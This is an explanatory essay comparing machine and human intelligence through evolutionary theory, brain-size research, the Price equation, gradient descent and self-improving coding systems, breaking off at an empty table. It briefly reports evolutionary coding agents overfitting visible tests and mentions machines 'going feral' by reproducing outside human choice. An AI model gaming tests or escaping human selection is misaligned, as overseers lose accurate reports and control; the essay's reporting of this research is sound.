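# How the evolution of machine intelligence differs from the evolution of human intelligence

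## What does it mean to say that machine intelligence evolves?

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. It arose over millions of years, and nobody planned it. Machine intelligence is only decades old. Engineers design the machines, training algorithms adjust the numbers inside them, and companies keep the versions that do well on tests and with customers. People have nonetheless spoken of machines "evolving" since the 1860s. They have used the word for several things, some of which a biologist would recognise as evolution, while others are closer to schooling or product design.

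The meaning we give to "evolves" matters because it can affect what kind of minds we expect machines to have. If machines evolve as animals did, we might expect them to develop the drives of animals. If they do not, their minds may be quite unlike ours, especially since they run on a different substrate (the physical material a mind runs on, such as nerve cells or electronic chips).

### What natural selection requires

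The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection*, in which the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. The first is variation, meaning that members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The second is that variants survive and reproduce at different rates, so they differ in fitness, the expected number of descendants or copies that a type leaves. The third is heredity, a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. A population will evolve while all three hold.

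The list does not include genes, and Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture. Natural selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are under natural selection. The things that evolve also don't have to be organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information in some viruses. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme copied it, with occasional mistakes. When the mixture also held a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and one mutant type took 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that began with equal numbers would hold about 35 mutants for every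 ordinary molecule after twenty minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

Chain letters, unlike RNA, do not come from living things. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of a letter that promised benefits to those who passed it on and threatened those who did not. Recipients seem to have photocopied it until the text was too faint to read, and then somebody retyped it and made mistakes. The 33 versions have 15 different titles, and an officer who loses his life in the older ones loses his wife in the later ones. The letters therefore had variation, and enough heredity for a computer to reconstruct their family tree. The evidence for differences in fitness is less direct, since nobody counted how many copies each version produced. But the passages that a letter needs to spread are the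 same in all the surviving versions, while names and sums of money vary freely, as one would expect if letters that lost those passages had stopped being copied. People have to copy a chain letter, as they do a car or a telephone, and Lewontin's conditions allow for that.

Lewontin's wording needs one correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observed that fitness itself need not pass from parent to offspring. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, but height makes no difference to success in the next. The population has still become taller. A heritable trait whose bearers leave more offspring is enough for evolution by natural selection, and Lewontin later put it that way himself.

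Two of Godfrey-Smith's side remarks are relevant to machines. The first is that variation does not have to be random. Natural selection can also act on changes that someone deliberately makes in a useful direction, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. The second is that biology has no theoretical need for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection, so breeding, in which people decide which variants reproduce, can also satisfy Lewontin's conditions. This makes the conditions easy to meet but not very informative, since the populations that produced wolves and lapdogs both met them. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich therefore treat the conditions as a bare minimum and ask how strongly Darwinian a given process is. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal cases because they spread at unequal rates but have no source of variation.

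### How engineers make a language model

Most of today's advanced AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple connected units called neurons, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit holds a number. To calculate it, the computer multiplies the number of each unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The connection strengths, called weights, hold what the network has learned. Engineers arrange the units in layers. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or objects, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. These features emerge in training rather than being written in by programmers. The network gives an answer to an example, and the training program measures the error. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or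 decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, over a vast number of examples. Networks have also grown much larger. According to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the physicist John Hopfield worked in 1982 with 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, while a large language model can have more than a trillion.

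A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the one the author wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run this stage for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or the result of an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's judgement that training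 on automatically checkable tasks became a major new stage in 2025. When training ends, the developer can run any number of identical copies of the finished model.

### Four meanings of machine evolution

When people say that a model evolved an ability during training, they are describing changes to a single network, whose weights the training program repeatedly revises. There is no population of networks leaving unequal numbers of copies, so Lewontin's conditions don't apply. People keep making the comparison because training, like natural selection, can build a complicated ability that nobody specified in advance.

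The word can also refer to the succession of models that engineers design, each an improvement on the last, in the way that telephones evolve. *Machine Evolution*, an online essay, gives the example of touchscreens, which displaced keypads because buyers preferred them, and lists how this process differs from biological evolution. Engineers introduce and remove changes on purpose. They also keep designs outside the machine, so they can revive an idea years after it has left the market, whereas a gene that has left the population is lost unless the same mutation happens again. AI developers also borrow improvements from one another, which Boudry and Friederich note mixes the lines of descent. One model can even literally inherit skill from another. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which transfers much of the teacher's skill without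 anyone having to understand it.

Evolutionary algorithms deliberately copy the process Darwin described. To design a wing, for example, a programmer starts with a population of random shapes, scores each in a simulation, discards the worst, and replaces them with altered or recombined copies of the best. Many rounds of this can produce very good shapes. The process has variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but the programmer decides what earns a high score, so its nearest biological counterpart is selective breeding, such as the breeding of pigeons.

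That leaves natural selection among machines that reproduce by themselves. No engineer or customer would decide which machines leave copies, so traits that helped a machine get itself copied would spread whether or not anybody wanted them. Boudry and Friederich speak of AI systems "going feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. The fact that models improve every year does not settle whether machines could come to meet Lewontin's conditions in this way.

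### Butler, Marshall and Turing

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, called The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English author Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, described the watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and asked who would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth. He answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection played among animals and plants, which makes his analogy one of selective breeding by people. He also saw that machines would need people to produce their offspring until they had reproductive organs of a kind hardly yet conceivable. Even so, he expected machines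 to end up as the masters, with people in the place of the horse and the dog. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant seriously.

The stricter idea followed within a few years. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of such speculation, describes a talk given in about 1867 by Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics. Marshall imagined a robot whose brain was a mass of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band between them tightened, so the robot learned by association. He then supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and that those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest. He concluded that natural selection would be in full operation. His account met all three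 of Lewontin's conditions about a century before Lewontin stated them, but hardly anyone knew of it because the paper remained unpublished until 1994.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, turned the comparison into a proposal for engineers in Turing (1950). That paper introduced the Turing test, a game in which a human judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could play this game if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a faster way, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

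Turing thought nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this procedure to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the procedure to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations occurring by chance.

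In Turing's scheme, only the search for a good child machine resembles evolution, and the teaching of any one machine is education. Machine learning today has much the same division. Engineers revise the network's structure from one model to the next, and they train each model through pretraining and reinforcement learning. Turing also foresaw that reward alone would not be enough, because the amount of information a pupil can get from rewards and punishments is limited by their number. The teacher therefore needs another channel, such as language, and pretraining on human text supplies one on a scale he did not imagine. He also predicted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, and developers still understand the inner workings of their models poorly.

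### From a different origin to a different mind

Turing's child machine was a route to something like an adult human mind, but Karpathy expects today's methods to lead elsewhere. In *The space of minds*, he pictures a large space of possible intelligences in which all animals, including people, occupy one small cloud. Language models run in a different substrate and learn by a different algorithm. In day-to-day operation they start from fixed weights, whereas animals learn continuously. Karpathy thinks the most important difference is the selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some variants persist or spread more than others. Animals were selected for survival in a dangerous world, while language models are selected for solving the set problem and winning the user's approval. In an interview that Willison excerpted, Karpathy compared language models to ghosts or spirits because developers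 train them by imitation of people and not by evolution.

The claim is that a different process and a different substrate may produce an intelligence that does not resemble ours. Few people would dispute that the process and substrate differ, but the inference is doubtful because different processes sometimes arrive at similar solutions. Biologists call this convergence, and the standard example is the octopus eye, which has a lens and a retina much like ours but evolved separately. Language models also have a more direct link to people, since they learn from human writing, and Karpathy concedes that this complicates the comparison. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants its models to have, the company refers to creating "non-human entities" but expects the model to reason with human concepts by default because it is trained on human text.

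Much also depends on what counts as resemblance. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can get the same answer to a sum, but they work it out differently, and only the child cares whether it is right. A machine might likewise match people in ability but have very different inner workings or motives, if it has motives at all. In 1863, Butler expected machines to surpass people in power and self-control but to feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition.

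## What selection pressures produced human intelligence?

Natural selection favours intelligence only where it helps organisms leave more descendants, and most organisms reproduce without a brain. A larger brain could spread among our ancestors only if it brought in enough extra food, safety or mates to outweigh the disadvantages of growing and running it. The benefit also had to be immediate, because selection cannot act on future benefits. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) raises this problem for language, which is very useful once everybody speaks, but that usefulness does not explain how language began. To explain human intelligence, we therefore have to identify what apes gained from being slightly cleverer millions of years ago.

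### Seven million years of brain growth

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago. The species on the human side are called hominins. Brains decay, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside fossil skulls. The average volumes below come from Tattersall's *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), and the ages are approximate. A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml.

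| Hominin | When it lived | Average volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million years ago | 609 ml |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.5 million to 100,000 years ago | 959 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
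| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* in the Ice Age | before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* today | present | 1,330 ml |

The table does not show a line of descent. Neanderthals were close relatives who overlapped in time with our own species, and a small-bodied hominin with a brain of only 426 ml was living in Indonesia about 100,000 years ago. Brain size also did not grow steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change again until 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. Stone toolmaking does not match these periods of growth well. According to Tattersall, small-brained hominins were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and their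 brains did not grow as a result.

Tattersall thinks such an irregular record counts against the idea that competition among hominins kept pushing brain size up. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, see a more regular pattern. They analysed 285 fossil skulls and repeated the analysis on a thousand versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and evolutionary relationships. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within each species, with no sign of jumps when new species appeared. This growth was faster in later species, as we would expect if larger brains helped create conditions that favoured still larger ones.

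### What a large brain costs

The brain makes up 2 or 3% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The share is about 52% in infants and peaks at around 66% during childhood, according to figures cited in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022).

Growing a large brain slows the growth of a child's body. McElreath (2018) explains in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the human brain stops growing by about the age of ten, long before the body does, and that other apes do not give the brain such priority. A human child therefore stays small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer, and others must feed it throughout. Birth is also dangerous, because a newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. Before modern surgery, an obstructed labour could easily kill both of them. Even so, a newborn's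 brain is less than a third of its adult size, and the child can do almost nothing for itself.

### Food and company

Being better at finding food might have outweighed some of these drawbacks. Fruit is scattered through a forest and ripens at different times, so an animal that lives on it has more to remember than one that eats leaves. The anthropologist Katherine Milton compared fruit-eating spider monkeys with leaf-eating howler monkeys in 1981, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. The spider monkeys had to search an area over 25 times as large and had brains more than twice the size.

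Comparing two species proves little, so *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140. The study left out humans as an extreme case and adjusted for body size and shared ancestry, since closely related species resemble each other anyway. Fruit-eaters had around 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017). Neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size.

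The result challenged the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates needed large brains to keep track of allies, rivals and relationships. Its best-known evidence came from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found in 1992 that primates living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. The hypothesis is attractive because clever rivals create pressure to become cleverer still, which fruit does not. But it can be hard to say what the hypothesis predicts. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes two earlier studies that were both presented as support for it, although one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species where both sexes have several partners. Even a firm correlation between brain size and group size wouldn't show which caused the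 other, since big brains may allow animals to live in big groups.

Dunbar replied to DeCasien and colleagues that diet and social life are compatible explanations, because better food makes a large brain possible and social life favors the evolution of one. He also objected that they should have measured the neocortex. The choice of measure seems to matter. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) pooled 44 published analyses and found that sociality is associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet is associated with brain size relative to body size.

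Grabowski and colleagues changed the statistical method instead. Most earlier comparisons treated each species as if its brain had adapted at once to its present way of life. Their model lets brain size lag behind, so a species' past diets and mating systems count too. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. More complex mating systems went with larger brains, but larger groups went with very slightly smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with Dunbar's hypothesis. The effect of diet also looked different from what DeCasien found. It seemed to come from leaves making brains smaller, perhaps because digesting them takes a large gut that uses a lot of energy, rather than from fruit making brains larger.

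Dunbar's latest version, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), argues that some primates protect themselves from predators by growing large bodies and others by living in large groups. Brain growth is associated with living in large groups, but only in species that also eat more fruit. Both diet and group living therefore matter in this account, though the evidence comes from only 31 pairs of related species.

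Sexual selection is another candidate. On this view, wit, music and storytelling are courtship displays, like a peacock's tail, and ancestors who chose clever partners made their descendants cleverer. People in many societies say they want an intelligent partner. But when one sex does most of the choosing, the display usually becomes exaggerated in the other, as in peacocks. Tsompanidis, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Placental Steroid Hypothesis of Human Brain Evolution* that the average differences between men's and women's brains are small, with a great deal of overlap. Choosiness in both sexes could explain this, but sexual selection would then be harder to recognise, because its clearest sign is a marked difference between the sexes.

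### Growing a human brain in a model

Comparisons among living primates cannot show why one lineage went so much further than the rest. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) therefore uses a mathematical model to find which conditions would produce a brain of human size. For simplicity, the model's population is all female. Each individual divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, at rates taken from real measurements, but it lets her learn skills that bring in more energy.

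A simulated woman faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The simulations varied the mix of challenges and let the pattern of growth evolve. The resulting adults best matched real women, whose brains weigh about 1.3 kg and bodies about 50 kg, when the mix was 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative challenges against nature, 10% competition between pairs, and almost no competition between individuals.

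Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skill instead of developing as much of her own. Competition between individuals either produced brains that were too large and bodies that were too small, or made energy so hard to obtain that growing a large brain or body was no longer worthwhile. The 60% is a share of the challenges faced, so it does not mean that nature explains 60% of brain size. Social life could also have shaped how people think without making their brains bigger.

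The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models the path to that endpoint. In this model, fertility depends on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries and everyone has the same chance of survival, so selection acts directly only on follicle number. Adult brain size still increases from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg as a by-product of selection for fertility, because under the right conditions the genetic changes that enlarge the brain also produce more follicles later in life. Without that link, adult brain size does not increase in the model.

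The word "by-product" can mislead, because the brain in the model supplies the skills that bring in energy for growth. But the model assumes that intelligence has no effect on survival, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the by-product result follows necessarily from this assumption. Real hominins could presumably save their lives by outwitting predators, and a model that included this might well show direct selection for intelligence.

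The same paper compares the model with fossils. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, but the match is less impressive because the researchers chose each species' mix of challenges to fit those sizes. How the model reaches those sizes is less convincing. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and the brains of simulated *Homo habilis* swing between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. The model is good evidence that human-sized brains could have evolved without direct selection for intelligence, but weak evidence that they did evolve that way.

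### Learning that accumulates

In these models, human-sized brains evolve only if someone who already knows a lot still benefits from learning more. A solitary learner would soon run out of useful things to discover, while a child surrounded by experts would still have more to learn. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may therefore have kept learning worthwhile. However, the model does not include teaching or imitation, and McElreath calls the connection to culture speculative.

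In *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of the rival theories, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) report that the number of steps needed to make a stone tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. The rise began close to the start of Gingerich's second period of brain growth, so the two may be related. Elaborate toolmaking cannot explain the first period, which began more than a million years earlier. The archaeological record does not rule out a role for knowledge of plants and animals, which would have left little trace.

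Culture accumulates because people copy one another accurately enough to keep an improvement. If somebody makes a better spear and others copy it, their children start with that spear and may improve it further. After many generations a group can have techniques that no member could have invented alone. This inherited learning passes on what individuals learned during their lifetimes, which genes do not do. A blacksmith's daughter is not born knowing how to forge iron, but she can learn the methods her father worked out without having to rediscover them.

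Much of human ability therefore comes from culture rather than genes. By Tattersall's figures, people today have brains about 11% smaller than those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, yet farming, writing and science have all appeared since. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so genes for reading have had little chance to spread. Children learn to read with brains that evolved for other purposes. Language models learn from the same accumulated knowledge during pretraining.

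Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that a problem of fixed difficulty cannot explain two million years of change, because selection would stop once brains were good enough to solve it. Rivals get harder to outwit as brains improve, and a growing culture leaves more to learn, but fruit does not get harder to find. Ben-Dor and Barkai propose that hunting drove the change, because large prey became scarcer and people had to live on smaller animals. On present evidence, better food probably supplied the energy for the human brain, and culture is the most likely reason it grew so much in our lineage, though nobody has shown this directly.

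### What this history left in people

Feelings do not fossilise, so the evidence for how this history shaped human motives is indirect and comes mainly from traits people share across societies, and often with other mammals. The most basic inheritance is a body that dies if neglected. Hunger, thirst and pain make people look after it whether or not they understand why. Emotions such as fear and disgust also prompt quick action when stopping to think could be fatal, as with a snake or rotten meat.

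Human childhood is long, so children's survival depended on attachment. Babies who did not cry for their parents, and parents who were not bothered by the crying, would have left few descendants. Adults also needed one another, since even a good hunter often catches nothing and has to eat from someone else's catch. Living in groups also gave people a sense of status. A person's standing can affect who shares food with them, who will have them as a partner and who helps with their children, which helps explain why people care so much about what others think of them. Where people learn skills from one another, experts also gain standing because others want to learn from them.

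Finally, selection acted on whole lives. The same person had to find food, avoid predators, get along with the neighbours, attract a partner and raise children. Complete failure at any one of these could end a line of descent, however well the person did at the others, and people often had no second chance after a mistake. These conditions favoured people who were reasonably good at many things and who badly wanted to stay alive.

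## How does training a machine differ from natural selection as a process?

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated abilities out of small improvements, and they share some mathematics. They differ most in how they determine which changes are improvements.

### One generation of natural selection

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bacteria carry a trait that gives them a 10% fitness advantage. If the other 900 leave an average of one descendant each, the carriers leave 110 in total. Carriers then make up 110 of the 1,010 bacteria in the next generation, or about 10.9%, up from 10%. No individual has improved, and the trait has spread only because its carriers left more descendants. If the advantage lasts, carriers will make up half the population after about 23 generations.

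The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, describes this kind of change for any trait. If z stands for the trait, the form used by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the population's average value of z from one generation to the next. On the right, w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. E(w Δz) is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' number of offspring. It covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

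For the bacteria, z is 1 in a carrier and 0 in the others, so its average is the proportion of carriers. The average number of offspring is 1.01, which gives carriers a relative fitness w of 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.089. The covariance of w and z is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages, which is 0.1 × 1.089 − 1 × 0.1, or about 0.0089. If offspring are like their parents, the second term is zero and the proportion rises from 0.1 to 0.1089. If mutation removes the trait from 1% of the carriers' offspring, the second term is about −0.0011 and the proportion rises only to 0.1078.

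The equation also shows that selection works only when fitness varies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the equation to fitness itself. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Once every member of the population is equally fit, the variance is zero and selection cannot raise average fitness any further, even if a much fitter type is possible.

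### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a network has a single weight and its error is (weight − 3)². On a graph, the error is a U-shaped curve that touches zero where the weight is 3. The training program does not know where the bottom is, but it can calculate the slope of the curve at the current weight. It then applies a rule that Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, write in symbols and that amounts to this:

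new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The engineers choose a small number called the learning rate. Each step multiplies it by the slope and subtracts the result from the weight. If the weight is 5, the error and the slope are both 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 4.6 and the error falls to 2.56. If the weight had started at 1, the slope would have been −4 and the same rule would have raised the weight to 1.4. The sign of the slope determines whether the weight rises or falls, and a steeper slope produces a larger step.

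In a real network the error depends on every weight at once. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, and so how each weight should be adjusted. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, even if the network has a trillion weights.

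Natural selection has no equivalent of this calculation. When a bacterium dies without dividing, nothing in its death identifies the gene responsible. A harmful gene becomes rarer only because, over many individuals and generations, its bearers leave fewer descendants than the rest.

### Variation, goals and inheritance

New variation in living things comes from mutation and, in sexual species, from the reshuffling of parents' genes. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and most of those that affect fitness reduce it. In training, the program calculates each change to the weights from the error, though chance still plays a part because engineers usually start with random weights and show the examples in random order.

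Natural selection also has no goal. An organism's fitness depends on everything that affects how many descendants it leaves, including predators and rivals that are evolving too. In training, people write a formula for error or reward, which usually stays the same throughout a stage of training. The formula may still reward something other than what they wanted.

Animals depend on teaching and imitation to inherit what others have learned. Machines routinely inherit learning because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, and developers can start a new model from an old one's weights. However, Erden and Faltings describe how a network that learns one task and then trains only on another tends to lose the first skill, because the later training reduces only the error on the new task.

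AI developers commonly borrow techniques from one another, but improvements in one animal species rarely reach another. A bat cannot acquire an owl's night vision, even if it would be useful. Bacteria, however, can pick up genes from unrelated strains, and people borrow techniques across cultures.

Training is also much faster than natural selection. The human line has gone through roughly a quarter of a million generations since it separated from the chimpanzees' seven million years ago. In 2024, Meta scheduled about 1.2 million training steps for its largest Llama 3 model, and these took months. But a step is not equivalent to a generation, because a generation tests every living member of a species at the same time, while a step tests one network on a batch of examples.

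### Are the processes closer than they look?

Random mutation can produce the same result as gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure in which a program makes small random changes to all of a network's weights and keeps them only if the error does not rise. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the average of many such runs follows a form of gradient descent. They also tested this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 mutation runs nearly matched the result of gradient descent, weight by weight.

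Mutation is much slower than calculated training, even though both move the network in the same direction. By Whitelam and colleagues' formula, the average progress from one mutation, relative to its size, shrinks with the square root of the number of weights. In a network with a trillion weights, an average mutation moves the network downhill by less than a millionth of the mutation's size. Mutation would need millions of attempts to get as far as one calculated step of the same length.

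The procedure also involves only one network, which never reproduces, so it is not natural selection as Lewontin defined it. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the procedure's rule for accepting mutations comes from physics and that evolutionary biologists can learn nothing from it.

Frank compares the two processes more broadly using the Price equation, in which the selection term is a slope multiplied by a variance. In the bacteria example, the slope is the difference in relative fitness between carriers and non-carriers, about 0.099, and the variance of the trait is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Their product is 0.0089, as before. Gradient descent multiplies a slope by a learning rate, so variation in a population plays the same role in the formula as the learning rate does in training. Frank presents the general formula that covers both processes as a mathematical structure, not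 an empirical hypothesis.

The same formula can describe very different processes. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* uses the known equivalence between selection among types and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Someone who gives a theory a 10% chance, and then sees evidence that is 1.1 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, should raise the chance to 10.9%. The calculation is the same as for the bacteria, even though updating a belief involves no reproduction.

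Grimmer therefore sets a stricter test by asking whether a training method could faithfully simulate an evolving population. Ordinary gradient descent can do this for asexual organisms if the program adds a particular kind of random noise, whose size depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variation changes. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, also needs a change to its formula. So the two processes can be made to match exactly, but engineers training a language model have no reason to do it.

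Other researchers argue that evolution resembles learning more than biologists have assumed. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) suggests that this could explain how an uninformed process produces designs that appear intelligent. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the mechanism. If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it also favours genetic connections that make them vary together. For example, if animals do best when their front and back legs match in length, selection may favour a pattern of growth in which a single mutation lengthens all four. If longer legs become useful later, the species can produce them without first producing many lopsided animals.

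The mutations are still random, but past selection has changed how they affect the body. Watson and colleagues compare this to a trained network that can handle new examples because they share the structure of its training examples. Evolution can do this without foresight as long as the future resembles the past. On this argument, natural selection is less blind than usually described, but it still has nothing like the separate adjustment that backpropagation computes for each weight.

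### Language models as a source of mutations

Engineers can also keep the cycle of variation and selection but replace random mutation with informed guesses. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs automatically. Language models read earlier programs and their scores, then propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new program and stores it in a database, from which it picks programs for the models to change next.

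AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions from its models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used weaker models and needed millions.

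*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as mimicking natural selection, but like other evolutionary algorithms it is closer to breeding, where people choose the goal. Choosing it can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The system also needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it cannot work on problems that require experiments by hand.

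A rising score does not show that such a system has invented anything. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the other attempts led nowhere. About 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Much of the search went into adjusting numbers, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored some programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had fitted the visible tests too closely on at least 30% of the problems.

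The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to the programs that make the improvements. It begins with one coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy. If the copy can still edit code, the system keeps it even when its score is lower, since a weak agent may lead to a strong one later.

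*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 rounds raised the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. Newer models score much higher, but this gain came without changing the language model's weights. The agents improved their tools and working methods, such as how they edited files and reviewed one another's solutions. The agents could not change the procedure that decided which of them produced offspring. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges agents partly by how well their descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

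### Three speeds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare natural selection with inherited learning and directed search. Individuals in the model choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. For example, birds might nest on high or low ground, where floods destroy the low nests in wet years and drought kills the chicks on high ground in dry years. All the birds face the same weather, so a family line that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. A line grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members on high ground equals the chance of a wet year.

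Now suppose that the chance of a wet year rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One bird in 10,000 already belongs to a line that nests on high ground 60% of the time, and the rest still do so 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses because its average behaviour is wrong, and count the generations until that loss falls to 1% of its initial value.

| How the population adapts | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
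|---|---|---|
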